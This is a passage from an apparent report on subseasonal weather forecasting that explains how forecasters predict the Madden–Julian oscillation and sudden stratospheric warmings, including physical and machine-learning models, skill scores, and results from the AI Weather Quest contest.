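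Madden and Julian used spectral analysis, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together over cycles of different lengths. Surface pressure and the east–west wind about 1.5 km up rose and fell together over cycles of 40 to 50 days, while the wind about 14 km up changed in the opposite direction to the wind below. This suggested a giant circulation cell along the equator, with air flowing one way near the surface and back the other way higher up.

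Madden and Julian had no reason to expect a cycle of that length, so the usual significance tests, which assume that a researcher chooses the period before looking at the data, did not apply. Julian showed that such a close match between unrelated records would still be rare. Their 1971 paper described the Canton Island result. For their 1972 paper, they added pressure records from 25 tropical stations and upper-air data from six, and found that the disturbance moved east and was strongest within ten degrees of the equator.

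The storms travel at about five meters per second, or 430 km a day, so they take roughly two and a half weeks to cross from the central Indian Ocean to the western Pacific. They seldom last much longer, but the wind and pressure signal reaches the rest of the tropics. Physics Today's *Resolving an Atmospheric Enigma* (2007) notes that the Madden–Julian oscillation is not a true oscillation, because its period varies and it comes in episodes. Forecasters therefore have to detect each event and cannot rely on the calendar.

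*Propagation of the Madden–Julian oscillation as a deterministic chaotic phenomenon* (Takasuka, Suematsu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the standard explanation for the eastward movement. The winds around the storms moisten the air to their east and dry the air to their west, so new storms form on the eastern side while old ones die out on the western side.

Researchers still disagree about whether the large-scale pattern or the smaller storms inside it drive the oscillation. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning the sources of MJO predictability*, tested this with neural networks that forecast the oscillation from a single variable, such as the water vapor in the air. The networks had skill for 15 days when given complete maps, 14 days when given only features wider than about 4,000 km, and 8 days when given only smaller features. The networks given only the smaller features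 worked by reconstructing the large pattern from the way those features were arranged. This favors the large-scale view, but the result depends on the definition of "large". With the dividing line at about 8,000 km, the smaller features sometimes gave the better forecast.

### How forecasters track it

The standard index, which Matthew Wheeler and Harry Hendon introduced in 2004, combines three quantities averaged between 15°S and 15°N: the east–west wind about 1.5 km up, the east–west wind about 12 km up, and the infrared radiation that the Earth emits to space. Tall storm clouds have cold tops that emit little infrared, so low values indicate storms. Forecasters first remove the seasonal cycle and slower changes such as El Niño. They then measure how closely the remaining anomalies match two fixed patterns, which gives two numbers, RMM1 and RMM2 (RMM stands for Real-time Multivariate MJO).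 The patterns are about a quarter of a cycle apart, so together they show both strength and position, as a sine and a cosine do for a point on a circle:

amplitude = √(RMM1² + RMM2²)

The angle of the point gives the position, which forecasters divide into eight phases. In phases 2 and 3 the storms are over the Indian Ocean, in 4 and 5 over Indonesia and its seas, and in 6 and 7 over the western Pacific. Phases 8 and 1 cover the Western Hemisphere and Africa.

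Forecasters usually call the oscillation active when the amplitude is at least 1. This threshold is low, because each component has a standard deviation of about 1, and two unrelated random series with that standard deviation would exceed it on 61% of days. Researchers who pick out individual events therefore often require steady eastward movement as well.

To score forecasts, researchers correlate the predicted pair of numbers (b₁, b₂) with the observed pair (a₁, a₂) over many forecasts:

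r = Σ(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / [√Σ(a₁² + a₂²) × √Σ(b₁² + b₂²)]

By convention, a forecast has skill as long as r is at least 0.5. Suppose every forecast gets the oscillation's amplitude right but its angle wrong by the same amount, θ. Then r = cos θ, which is 0.5 when θ is 60 degrees. An error of 60 degrees is one and a third phases, or eight days early or late in a 48-day cycle.

If the forecasts are typically as strong as the real oscillation, their mean squared error is 2(1 − r) times that of climatology, which here means a forecast of no oscillation. The two errors are equal at the threshold of r = 0.5, so a full-strength forecast no longer beats climatology there. The forecasts still contain some information at that point, because halving their strength would cut the error by a quarter. Halving them would not change r, however, so a model can score well on correlation while its oscillation is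 much too weak.

### How far ahead forecasts reach

Even a perfect model could forecast the oscillation only about five to seven weeks ahead, according to de Burgh-Day, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction*. This intrinsic limit exists because small errors in the model's starting state are unavoidable. Researchers can only estimate such limits with imperfect models, as the National Academies point out, so the figure may change. Operational models forecast the oscillation only about three weeks ahead on average, according to Wang, Duan and Wei (2026) in *A novel insight into MJO predictability*.

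Progress with physical models has been steady but slow. *The WWRP/WCRP S2S project and its achievements* (Vitart, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) compared the 2015 and 2023 versions of nine centers' models on the same winters, from 1999 to 2010, and found an average gain of three days in forecast range. Because the winters were the same, the gain reflects better forecasting systems and not an easier period. At that rate, extending the range from three weeks to five would take almost 40 years.

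Machine learning may speed this up. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) describes the first machine-learning model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has built for the subseasonal range. The model predicted the storm component of the index, which comes from infrared radiation, with skill for 33 days, compared with 25 for ECMWF's physical model. On the full index, which depends mostly on winds, it matched the physical model or beat it by a smaller margin, and its advantage in probability forecasts was not statistically significant beyond day 12.

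Schloer and colleagues caution that they tested the model on only five years, 2007 to 2011, and that the result may depend on the period. There are only a handful of events a year, so the test probably covered a few dozen at most. They kept those years out of the training data but trained the model on years before and after them, whereas a real forecast could not learn from later years. The eight-day gain is statistically significant within the sample, but it needs to be confirmed in real-time forecasts.

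De Burgh-Day and colleagues tested two older AI models, GraphCast and FourCastNetV2, which were built for ordinary weather forecasts. Neither model predicts infrared radiation, so they used a version of the index based only on winds. In forecasts covering 38 years, FourCastNetV2 was the most skillful system for about the first 15 days. After that, the average of nine runs of the Australian weather bureau's physical model did better, though FourCastNetV2 still beat the individual runs out to 30 days. GraphCast's oscillation became too strong after two weeks and moved too slowly.

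The 38 years overlapped with the training data, which probably inflated both AI models' scores. De Burgh-Day and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a later period of two and a half years. FourCastNetV2 remained competitive with single runs of a newer physical model, while GraphCast did much worse, partly because the period was too short to correct for each model's average errors. The results suggest that a model can follow the oscillation for weeks without any information from below the ocean surface, and that AI models need ensembles to compete with the average of many physical runs.

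The forecast range also depends heavily on how researchers define the oscillation. In *A more predictable Madden-Julian Oscillation index derived from Koopman spectral analysis*, Valva and Gerber (2026) built an index from patterns that repeat regularly in past data. They forecast it by finding similar past situations and seeing what followed. The table compares their results with others.

| Source | Method | Quantity forecast | Days of skill |
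|---|---|---|---|
| Valva and Gerber | Operational physical models | Standard index | 13 to 35 |
| Valva and Gerber | Similar past situations | Standard index | 11 |
| Valva and Gerber | Similar past situations | Smooth index | 46 |
| Yao and colleagues | Neural network, 18 variables | Standard index | 21 |
| Yao and colleagues | Neural network, 18 variables | Separate storm-only index | 33 |
| Schloer and colleagues | ECMWF physical model | Storm component of standard index | 25 |
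| Schloer and colleagues | AIFS-SUBS | Storm component of standard index | 33 |

The same simple method predicted the smooth index four times as far ahead as the standard one. But the correlation between the two indices from December to April is only 0.51, so even a perfect forecast of the smooth index would barely pass the threshold as a forecast of the standard one. Valva and Gerber argue that the smooth index may be a better target, because both indices are associated with much the same average pattern of tropical rain. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't mean anyone can forecast the rain itself 46 days ahead.

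### Why forecasts weaken over Indonesia

Forecasts lose skill especially fast as the oscillation crosses the Maritime Continent, the meteorological name for Indonesia and the surrounding islands and seas. Many real events die out there. Takasuka and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 60% of November events fail to reach the western Pacific, compared with about 25% of events from December to February. Models also often show events dying out there when the real ones get across.

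The usual explanation is that the models have faults:

- Mountains and coastlines disrupt the low-level winds that carry moisture ahead of the storms, and models represent this poorly.
- The islands heat up each day and set off storms of their own, and models struggle with the effect of this daily cycle on the slower oscillation.
- Many models are too dry over the region to sustain the storms.

Wang and colleagues showed that errors in the starting state can also stop the oscillation in a forecast. They took 87 real events that crossed the region and examined past forecasts from three centers, started one to two weeks before each event arrived. Each forecast was an ensemble of runs that used the same model and differed only in their starting state. In 38% to 69% of the forecasts, depending on the center, the oscillation crossed the region in some runs but not in others. The runs in which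 it crossed also stayed skillful at least six days longer, partly because the study included only real events that crossed.

They then used a climate model to search for the most damaging starting errors, and found that errors in moisture over the Indian Ocean mattered most. The worst-case errors slowed the oscillation or turned it back in two of four simulated events, and weakened it in the other two. Both effects involved waves that travel west along the equator and bring dry air into the storms' path. Random moisture errors of the same size did almost nothing, and errors taken from a real forecasting system had an intermediate effect. Better moisture measurements should therefore help, but probably less than the worst case suggests.

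A US experiment also suggests that the starting state matters. NOAA's *In brief* summary of work by Lisa Bengtsson and colleagues (2025) describes forecasts of 15 strong events from two slightly different atmospheric starting states, with the same ocean, ice and land. The forecasts still differed considerably several weeks later. The oscillation was stronger when the atmosphere started out slightly less stable, especially because of temperatures at upper levels. Wang and colleagues could not have found this effect because they changed only the lower half of the atmosphere.

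Better measurements may not remove all the uncertainty. Takasuka and colleagues ran 4,000 simulations of two events from late 2018 on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The November event had one most likely date of arrival in the western Pacific, while the December event had two, around 22 and 30 December, even though the ocean conditions were the same in every run. The real storms arrived on about 23 December. Small differences in how the tropical storms interacted with waves from the middle latitudes determined which date a run followed. Samples of 100 or 500 runs did not reveal the two dates, and the largest operational ensemble that Vitart and colleagues list has 101. In a 48-day cycle, an eight-day error is about enough to bring the correlation down to 0.5. The study covers two events in one model, so nobody knows how often an event has two likely arrival dates.

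Forecasters can also correct a model's output afterward. *A Physics-Guided AI Cascaded Corrector Model Significantly Extends Madden-Julian Oscillation Prediction Skill* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that does this. It extended three centers' forecasts by two to eight days, partly by keeping the predicted oscillation moving past Indonesia. The largest gain was for ECMWF, from 18 to 26 days. However, the eight-day figure is doubtful, because Yao and colleagues report 30 days for ECMWF's uncorrected forecasts, and Zhou and colleagues had an incomplete set of those forecasts.

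All of this concerns events already under way. Predicting when a new one will begin is still hard, even for machine-learning models, according to Peng, Mu and Li, partly because observations over the tropical oceans are sparse.

### Tropical cyclones and mid-latitude weather

Tropical cyclones form more often where the oscillation enhances storms and less often where it suppresses them, so the area of higher risk moves east with it. Schloer and colleagues compared June to November cyclone activity in each phase with the activity produced by ECMWF's physical model and a version of AIFS-SUBS. Both models reproduced the main eastward shift, but they did less well in the South Pacific in phases 2 and 3 and in part of the northwestern Pacific in phases 6 and 7. The models therefore reproduce the link between the oscillation and cyclones roughly correctly, which is easier than correctly forecasting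 cyclone activity three weeks ahead.

The oscillation affects the middle latitudes through a teleconnection. Its storms release heat high in the tropical atmosphere, which disturbs the surrounding flow and sends a train of Rossby waves, or broad meanders in the flow, toward higher latitudes. According to NOAA, the effects can include extreme rain on the US west coast. Wang and colleagues list cold surges in East Asia.

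Models generally make these effects too weak over the North Pacific, the North Atlantic and Europe. One reason is that the oscillation fades too quickly in the models, which Schloer and colleagues describe as a leading source of error in its teleconnections. AIFS-SUBS has the same fault to a smaller degree. Errors in the jet streams could also contribute, because the waves travel through them. Vitart and colleagues consider the cause unsettled.

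In the earlier example, a slow variable explains 10% of the variance of daily weather. Suppose a model gets the timing of this effect right but makes it only half as strong as it really is. The table shows how this affects the forecast, measured by the correlation between the average of the model's runs and the actual weather on a single day.

| | Average of 10 runs | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
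| Effect at full strength | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Effect at half strength | 0.14 | 0.27 |

Noise hides much of the weakened signal when there are few runs, but most of the correlation survives with a hundred. Even then, the forecast probabilities will stay too close to climatology unless the forecaster rescales them. The calculation assumes that the model puts the effect in the right place, which is not certain. It may help explain why Vitart and colleagues call the weak teleconnections an important barrier to skill in the northern middle latitudes, but also cite a 2023 study in which they seemed to make monthly forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation only modestly worse.

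Better forecasts of the tropics have so far done little to improve forecasts for the Atlantic. Between 2015 and 2023, the models' forecast range grew by three days for the Madden–Julian oscillation, but only from 10.4 to 11.5 days for the North Atlantic Oscillation.

### Zhang's objection

Chidong Zhang, a scientist at a NOAA laboratory in Seattle, has questioned whether it makes sense to call the oscillation a source of predictability. The conference abstract *Sources of S2S and MJO predictability* (Zhang, 2024) observes that the supposed sources of subseasonal skill have in practice become the main targets of subseasonal forecasting. If forecasters struggle to predict the oscillation, especially across Indonesia, its own predictability needs explaining. An earlier abstract, *Sources of MJO and S2S Predictability* (2024), makes the same point about stratospheric conditions, ocean heat, soil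 moisture and sea ice. It asks whether all subseasonal predictability lies in the starting state, since the most successful models calculate the ocean and land along with the atmosphere.

The objection is correct about the oscillation. A forecaster has to predict the oscillation first and then use it to predict the weather, so errors in the first step carry over into the second. In the earlier example, a forecaster who knew the signal exactly could predict a seven-day average with a correlation of 0.42. If the forecast of the oscillation has a correlation of 0.5 with what happens, that correlation drops to about 0.21. So a model that has "skill" in predicting the oscillation at day 30 may have very little in predicting the weather that depends on it.

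But even an imperfectly predictable source is useful if it can be predicted further ahead than the weather it influences. The oscillation can be predicted three or four weeks ahead, compared with about two weeks for daily weather. Forecasters can also use it without predicting it far ahead. The waves it sends out take a week or more to develop, so storms that satellites can see over the Indian Ocean today already affect the odds for later weather elsewhere. An active, well-observed event therefore creates a "window of opportunity" when forecasts are more skillful than usual, which a quiet spell does not.

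Zhang's question about the starting state is partly a matter of definition, because Lorenz already counted today's ocean temperature as part of that state. When Takasuka and colleagues simulated the December event with November's ocean temperatures, the second arrival date disappeared. The slowly changing ocean therefore determined which outcomes were possible, while small details of the faster-changing atmosphere determined which one occurred.

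Zhang also wrote that nobody knew which parts of the starting state matter most. Researchers now have candidates, in moisture over the Indian Ocean and temperature at upper levels, but the evidence for each comes from a few cases and one or two models. Forecasts have skill out to three weeks and the estimated limit is five to seven, so there may be two to four weeks to gain. How to gain them will remain unclear until someone tests the candidates together in a working forecast system.

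## Sudden stratospheric warmings: hard to foresee, useful once they start

About every second winter, the strong winds that circle the Arctic in the stratosphere break down within days, and the air there warms by around 50°C over the pole. Meteorologists call this a sudden stratospheric warming. Forecasters can seldom predict one more than about two weeks ahead, whereas they can often predict an El Niño months in advance. But once a warming has occurred, it can make cold weather in northern Europe more likely for up to two months.

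### How the polar vortex breaks down

The stratosphere lies above the troposphere, the layer where weather happens, and extends from roughly 10 to 50 km up. In winter the Arctic stratosphere gets no sunlight and becomes very cold. The contrast with warmer air farther south maintains a strong westerly wind around the pole, called the polar vortex. Forecasters measure its strength by averaging the west–east wind around the globe at 60°N, about 30 km up, where the pressure is 10 hectopascals (hPa). From November to March this average wind exceeds 41 meters per second about a fifth of the time. By the standard definition, a major warming occurs when it blows from the east instead.

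*The role of the stratosphere in subseasonal to seasonal prediction part I* (Domeisen, Butler and colleagues, 2020) reports one major warming every two winters on average, but the number varies a lot. The winter of 2023–24 had three, which should happen about once in 250 years, according to the Met Office's *One in 250-year event underway high in the atmosphere*.

Waves from below cause most of the disruption to the polar vortex. Mountain ranges and the contrast between land and sea bend the winds of the troposphere into planetary waves, the largest Rossby waves, which have only one or two crests around the hemisphere. In winter these waves can travel up into the stratosphere, where they grow as the air thins and eventually break, which slows the vortex. Air then moves toward the pole and sinks, warming as it is compressed. A strong burst of waves can push the vortex off the pole (a displacement)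 or tear it in two (a split). Some warmings have no clear trigger in the weather below, because the vortex's response to the waves also depends on its state.

The definition sets a sharp cutoff on a continuous range. On 24 November 2025 the wind at 60°N had dropped to 0.3 meters per second, as Finnis (2025) reported in *Sudden Stratospheric Warming possible very soon*. The weather website Ventusky (2025) had published a forecast of a record-early warming. David Tichopád of Masaryk University later classed the event as minor, meaning it fell short of a major warming.

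### Why the effects last for weeks

Planetary waves can travel upward only through westerly winds. Once those winds reverse, new waves cannot reach the upper stratosphere, so they break lower down and prolong the disturbance there. The lower stratosphere also loses heat slowly by radiation, so an unusually warm layer about 15 km up takes weeks to return to normal, compared with days near the top of the stratosphere. Researchers are unsure how much of the disturbance lasts because of this slow heat loss and how much because of the waves.

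The idea of using this persistence in forecasts goes back largely to Mark Baldwin and Timothy Dunkerton's *Stratospheric Harbingers of Anomalous Weather Regimes* (2001). They measured the strength of the circulation around the pole at many heights, using daily records from 1958 to 1999. They picked out 18 times when the vortex became very weak and 30 when it became very strong, lined up the events in each group by starting date, and averaged them. In these averages, the unusual circulation appeared first in the upper stratosphere, moved down to the lower stratosphere and stayed there for about two months.

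In the 60 days after a weak-vortex event began, average surface pressure was high over the Arctic and lower to the south. Over the Atlantic, this pattern corresponds to the negative phase of the North Atlantic Oscillation. The jet stream weakens and shifts south, less of the ocean's mild air reaches northern Europe, and more storms cross southern Europe. Strong-vortex events had the opposite effect.

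A composite of 18 events is a weak guide to any single one. It also doesn't prove that the stratosphere caused the change at the surface, since waves from below could have affected both. *Long-range prediction and the stratosphere* (Scaife, Baldwin and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments that addressed this second problem by disturbing only the stratosphere in a model. A similar pattern followed at the surface.

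How the effect reaches the ground is less clear. Domeisen, Butler and colleagues compared temperature in the lower stratosphere with air pressure at different heights over the Arctic in the second part of *The Role of the Stratosphere in Subseasonal to Seasonal Prediction*. A typical warm anomaly went with a pressure increase of about 2 hPa at a height of about 16 km. The increase peaked again at the surface, even though air leaking out of the polar region at lower levels should have weakened it, so processes in the troposphere must amplify it. The surface peak came about three days after the stratospheric anomaly, and some of the effect lasted for up to 60 days.

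### How far ahead forecasters can predict a warming

The stratosphere is usually easier to forecast than the weather below it. In the first part of their study, Domeisen and colleagues examined past forecasts from nine centers. In the Northern Hemisphere winter, the correlation between the forecast and observed large-scale flow stayed above 0.6 for an average of 16 days about 20 km up, compared with 8 days in the middle of the troposphere. Models that represented the whole stratosphere reached 18 days, and the others reached less than 14.

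A sudden breakdown is much harder to predict. Domeisen and colleagues took 11 midwinter warmings between 1996 and 2010 and counted the runs that predicted a reversal within three days of the real date:

- More than 25 days ahead, fewer than 10% of runs did so.
- Up to about 15 days ahead, the share was above the rate of false alarms in most models, so the forecasts had some skill.
- Only in the last 10 days did the share exceed half.

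Strong-vortex events were easier to predict, with more than 75% of runs correct up to 10 days ahead. Domeisen and colleagues attribute this to the vortex strengthening slowly as the air cools, whereas breaking waves can change the flow abruptly. Forecasting a warming therefore depends on predicting the weather systems that send up the waves, which is possible only about two weeks ahead.

Some warmings give more notice than others. Chwat, Garfinkel and colleagues, in *Which Stratospheric Sudden Warming Events are Most Predictable?*, compared ten events from 1999 to 2009 in ten models, and found one that forecasters could have foreseen more than 20 days ahead. Four factors distinguished the more predictable events:

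- an active Madden–Julian oscillation with storms over the western Pacific
- easterly winds in the tropical lower stratosphere, where the wind direction alternates over a cycle of a little more than two years
- a strong warming
- a strong pulse of waves in the week before

Only the first two are known early enough for a forecaster to judge, three weeks ahead, that a forecast deserves more trust than usual. Chwat and colleagues also found that it mattered comparatively little whether the vortex split or moved off the pole. Domeisen and colleagues found splits harder to forecast, but they studied only five splits and six displacements and describe the statistical support as limited.

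Slow influences can also change the odds of a warming without indicating its date. In ECMWF's past forecasts, easterly winds over the Arctic were 66% more likely when winds in the tropical stratosphere were easterly rather than westerly, and 30% more likely during El Niño than during La Niña. These are relative changes, so a 10% chance during La Niña would rise to only 13% during El Niño. Even the El Niño effect is uncertain, because the observed effect in those years was the opposite.

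Machine learning has so far produced similar forecast ranges. *Efficient Generative AI Boosts Probabilistic Forecasting of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings* (2025) tested an AI model, FM-Cast, on 18 major warmings from 1998 to 2024. The model predicted the start, strength and shape of most of them up to 15 days ahead. A separate experiment gave the model perfect information about the troposphere and found that some warmings needed continuous waves from below, while others needed only an initial trigger and then developed from conditions already in the stratosphere. Forecasters might be able to predict the second type a few days earlier if they could recognize the trigger.

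The warming of 24 January 2009 split the polar vortex. Schloer and colleagues compared forecasts that started on 13 January, 11 days before the reversal. Half of the runs of AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF's machine-learning model, predicted a reversal, but none of the runs of ECMWF's physical model did. Schloer and colleagues chose this case as an example, however. Across all dates in the Northern Hemisphere, the two models forecast the stratosphere about equally well, and AIFS-SUBS was slightly worse in the first week.

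### What a warming adds to the forecast

Scaife and colleagues report that the usual surface pattern follows about 70% of warmings. Suppose this means that the North Atlantic Oscillation is negative on average over the following weeks, and that without a warming the chance of this is 50%. A forecaster's odds then depend on how certain the warming is:

| Situation | Chance of a warming | Chance of a negative oscillation afterward |
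|---|---|---|
| Several weeks ahead | 10% | 52% |
| About 10 days ahead | 50% | 60% |
| After the reversal | 100% | 70% |

Several weeks ahead, the forecast is hardly better than climatology. Most of the improvement comes in the last ten days before the reversal and when it occurs. If the oscillation follows a bell curve and its spread doesn't change, a 70% chance of a below-average value means the average has dropped by about half a standard deviation. The chance of a value in the lowest third then rises from 33% to 54%. In the earlier example of a strong El Niño, the chance of rainfall in the highest third rose to 66%.

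Other estimates of how often a warming affects the surface are lower, partly because they use stricter definitions. The test period for AIFS-SUBS contained only four real warmings, so Schloer and colleagues counted the warmings that the models produced on their own 10 to 36 days into forecasts from five winters. Of the 112 in AIFS-SUBS, 49% strongly affected the surface, as did 51% of the 98 in the physical model. Both totals correspond to about one warming every two winters, as in reality, and chance could easily explain the difference between them.

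The composites from both models showed cold, dry weather in northern Europe and warm, wet weather in southern Europe, much as in the observations. AIFS-SUBS has therefore learned a realistic link between the stratosphere and the surface, although half of its warmings had no strong effect. A strong effect can also occur by chance in an ordinary winter, so the 49% does not measure how much a warming raises the odds of one.

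Once a warming is under way, forecasters can identify some of the cases likely to have a stronger effect. Scaife and colleagues note that the effect tends to be strongest when the vortex in the lower stratosphere is already weak at the time of the reversal, and grows roughly in proportion to the anomaly there. Some warmings end quickly because the stratosphere reflects the planetary waves back down. According to the British forecasting website Netweather, these "reflecting" events strengthen the westerly winds over the North Atlantic and tend to bring cold to North America instead of Europe.

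In the second part of their study, Domeisen and colleagues tested more directly whether forecasts improve after a warming. They compared forecasts that started when the vortex wind was below 5 meters per second with forecasts from the same calendar dates in other years, scoring the average temperature near the ground in weeks three and four. The weak-vortex forecasts correlated better with observations over eastern Russia, the central United States and the Middle East, though the increase was statistically significant in only about half the models for each region.

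Over Europe, where the surface effect is best known, the correlation was lower, significantly so in three of eight models. The region Domeisen and colleagues scored runs from 45°N to 60°N and from Britain to western Russia, so it leaves out most of Scandinavia. In the models, the boundary between the cold north and the warm south crosses the middle of this region, while in the observations it lay farther north. A small error in its position can make a forecast of cold wrong. With so few events, they could not tell whether the models had put the boundary in the wrong place or unrelated weather had shifted it in the observations.

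Forecasts of the broad pressure pattern improved more consistently than forecasts of temperature. In his doctoral thesis, Jonas Spaeth found that a weak vortex also changes how certain a forecast is. Three to five weeks ahead, the spread of pressure forecasts shrank over northern Europe and grew over southern Europe, by up to about 25%, because the storm track had moved south. The evidence supports better pressure and storm forecasts in weeks three to five, but an improvement in temperature forecasts remains unproven in much of Europe. For week six, the evidence comes mainly from how long the anomalies last, not from forecast scores.

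Models may also understate what they can predict. Domeisen and colleagues calculated a ratio for winter forecasts:

ratio = r × (total standard deviation of the runs) / (standard deviation of their average)

Here r is the correlation between the average forecast and the observations. The ratio is 1 if the predicted signal is as strong as r justifies. It typically began to rise after 10 to 20 days and reached 1.5 to 3 in the troposphere, so the predicted signal was a third to two-thirds as strong as it should have been. Forecasters can correct for this by rescaling the signal, as they can with the Madden–Julian oscillation's weak teleconnections.

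Adding the stratosphere improves forecasts only slightly when the gain is averaged over a whole winter. When Schloer and colleagues added stratospheric levels to AIFS-SUBS, its scores for the lower and middle troposphere improved by 1–2% in the Northern Hemisphere winter. The gain is probably small partly because most forecasts do not start near a warming. Those that do can fall in a window of opportunity, a period when forecasts are more accurate than usual.

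### February 2018

The vortex split in February 2018, and the wind reversed on the 12th. Scaife and colleagues write that forecasters could have predicted the event at least two weeks ahead, and show an average of Met Office forecasts that started between 8 and 22 January. Alexey Karpechko and colleagues were more cautious in *Predicting Sudden Stratospheric Warming 2018 and Its Climate Impacts With a Multimodel Ensemble* (2018). On 1 February, 11 days before the reversal, the combined forecast of several centers gave about three times the usual odds of a warming. On 8 February it predicted the warming and a long spell of cold at the surface. The two accounts are compatible, because an average can shift toward a weaker vortex well before most individual runs show a reversal.

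The cold reached Britain just over two weeks after the reversal. According to Netweather, easterly winds brought snow showers on 27 and 28 February, and heavy snow in the south on 1 March led the Met Office to issue a rare red warning. Snow and easterly winds returned on 17 and 18 March, in the fifth week. In southern Europe, storms abruptly ended a drought in Spain and Portugal. A forecaster relying on the usual pattern after a warming would have been right about the general outlook for more than a month, but could not have said in mid-February which days it would snow.

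The warming was probably not the only cause of the cold. Karpechko and colleagues found that the forecasts from 1 February already predicted some of the later cold over northern Eurasia, even though they did not capture the stratosphere's effect well. Persistent weather patterns in the troposphere explained that part of the forecast.

### March 2026

The most recent major warming of the 2025–26 winter had a different outcome in Britain. The Watchers' *Polar vortex split to impact Northern Hemisphere weather in March 2026* (2026) reported a forecast that the wind would reverse between 28 February and 1 March and that this would likely change the weather over Europe and North America. The wind reversed on 4 March, a few days later than forecast, and the vortex split that week.

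On 5 March, Finnis (2026) wrote that models showed the stratospheric warming's effect reaching the troposphere slowly. In their forecasts, both the Arctic Oscillation and the North Atlantic Oscillation stayed positive until after the middle of the month, the opposite of the usual response. In the second half of March, Britain had its warmest weather of the year so far, and some places reached 20°C for the first time in 2026. The Met Office's *10‑day trend* (2026) attributed the warmth to high pressure, which a strongly meandering jet stream had allowed to build over the country.

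A forecaster who expected cold in Britain because 70% of warmings bring it would have been wrong for at least the first two weeks. Model runs started after the reversal gave better guidance. One country's weather over a few weeks is little evidence about the general link, and such failures should be common if only 50% to 70% of warmings have the usual effect.

The time of year may also matter. The vortex disappears every spring in what meteorologists call the final warming, which can affect surface weather differently from a midwinter event. A late reversal can merge with this final warming. In 2025 the wind reversed around 9 March and never properly recovered, according to *An early but interesting end to the 2024-25 polar vortex season* (2025).

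### November 2026

The next warming came unusually early. September's seasonal forecasts from ECMWF and the Met Office had pointed to a weaker vortex around January 2027 (Smith, *Polar Vortex Is Already Forming For 2026-2027*). The first public signs of an earlier disruption appeared in late October, and on the 25th Hamilton (2026) described signs that the vortex was weakening in *The polar vortex could make history before winter even begins*.

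By about 4 November, a major warming looked likely within days, according to Netweather's *Earliest major sudden stratospheric warming of the satellite era forecast* (2026). Netweather considered effects on the weather unlikely in November and very uncertain in December. An AFP report in Muser Press, *Polar vortex faltering weeks earlier than ever recorded* (2026), put more emphasis on the increased risk of cold snaps across the Northern Hemisphere. The warming came about 18 days earlier than the previous record but was brief, according to Netweather's *Weather models confirm earliest Sudden Stratospheric Warming on record*.

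The week or two of notice was typical, and the seasonal forecasts gave no useful warning of the timing. The surface effect is harder to judge than usual because forecasters have no earlier major warming from the first half of November to compare it with. The Met Office's *Could we see a cold winter ahead?* (2026) lists both the warming and the strong El Niño among the influences on Britain's coming winter. If the effect lasts two months, it will run into January 2027, when the seasonal forecasts already showed the vortex weakening. Forecasters may then find it hard to tell a delayed effect of the November warming from the start of a new disturbance.

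## How much skill is left in weeks three and four

El Niño, the Madden–Julian oscillation and a disturbed polar vortex can all affect the same week, so a forecast for three or four weeks ahead has to combine them. The AI Weather Quest, a contest that ECMWF opened on 14 August 2025, measures how well entrants can do this in real time. In its first six months, only a few entries beat climatology in both week three and week four, and by small margins. But small scores can reflect real information, and there are signs that forecasters are not yet using all of it.

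### How the contest works

ECMWF asks teams to submit forecasts every week for a global grid with cells 1.5 degrees wide. They forecast average temperature near the ground and total rain and snow, both over land only, and average sea-level pressure over the whole globe. Each forecast covers days 19–25 and days 26–32, which ECMWF calls weeks three and four. For each cell, teams give the chances of five categories, ordered from lowest to highest values, that each have a 20% chance under climatology.

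Contest scores are more trustworthy than scores from forecasts of past years, because a team cannot tune a real-time forecast to an outcome that has not happened yet. But the record is short, since the first year had only four 13-week seasons. Teams may enter up to three models, and ECMWF ranks each team by its best one. This makes teams with several entries look slightly better than they are, because the best of three has usually had some luck.

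### What the scores mean

The contest uses the ranked probability skill score (RPSS), which penalizes a forecast more the further its probabilities lie from the category that occurs. Take a forecast of 15, 15, 20, 20 and 30%, from the lowest category to the highest. Adding up from the bottom gives the chances of falling below each of the four boundaries between categories: 15, 30, 50 and 70%. Under climatology these chances are 20, 40, 60 and 80%. The outcome at each boundary is 1 if the value fell below it and 0 if not, and the penalty is

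penalty = sum over the four boundaries of (forecast chance − outcome)²

RPSS = 1 − (average penalty of the forecast) / (average penalty of climatology)

If the highest category occurs, the forecast's penalty is 0.15² + 0.30² + 0.50² + 0.70² = 0.85. Climatology's penalty is 1.20, so the score is 1 − 0.85/1.20, or +0.29.

| Category that occurs | Forecast chance | Forecast penalty | Climatology penalty | Score |
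|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 15% | 1.55 | 1.20 | −0.29 |
| Second | 15% | 0.85 | 0.60 | −0.42 |
| Middle | 20% | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.13 |
| Fourth | 20% | 0.45 | 0.60 | +0.25 |
| Highest | 30% | 0.85 | 1.20 | +0.29 |
| Average, if the chances are exactly right | | 0.80 | 0.83 | +0.04 |

A forecaster who knows that the chance of the highest category has risen from 20% to 30% scores only +0.04 on average. Scores for single forecasts vary far more than that, and it would take about 260 independent forecasts of this kind to distinguish the forecaster's skill from luck. One season supplies only 13 for each place and forecast window, so scores mean little unless they are pooled over many regions.

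The score can also be compared with the correlations in earlier sections. If the signal and the weather follow bell curves and the probabilities are exactly right, the score is roughly 0.57 times the square of the correlation, or slightly more for strong signals:

| Correlation with the outcome | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average RPSS | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

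A forecast based on a slow variable that explains 10% of the variance would therefore score about 0.06, even if the forecaster knew the variable's value exactly.

### Results of the first year

*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 teams had entered 74 models by March 2026. Five models beat climatology at both ranges in autumn, and seven did so in winter. Talib and colleagues took the increase as a sign that teams were improving their systems, but the number of entries eligible for a full ranking also rose, from 13 to 18 (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026, *AI Weather Quest at mid-year*). The share that beat climatology therefore hardly changed, going from 38% to 39%.

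An analysis in ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) is consistent with this. Most of the year's growth in the number of skillful models came from new entries, while the number of established models scoring above climatology stayed fairly stable.

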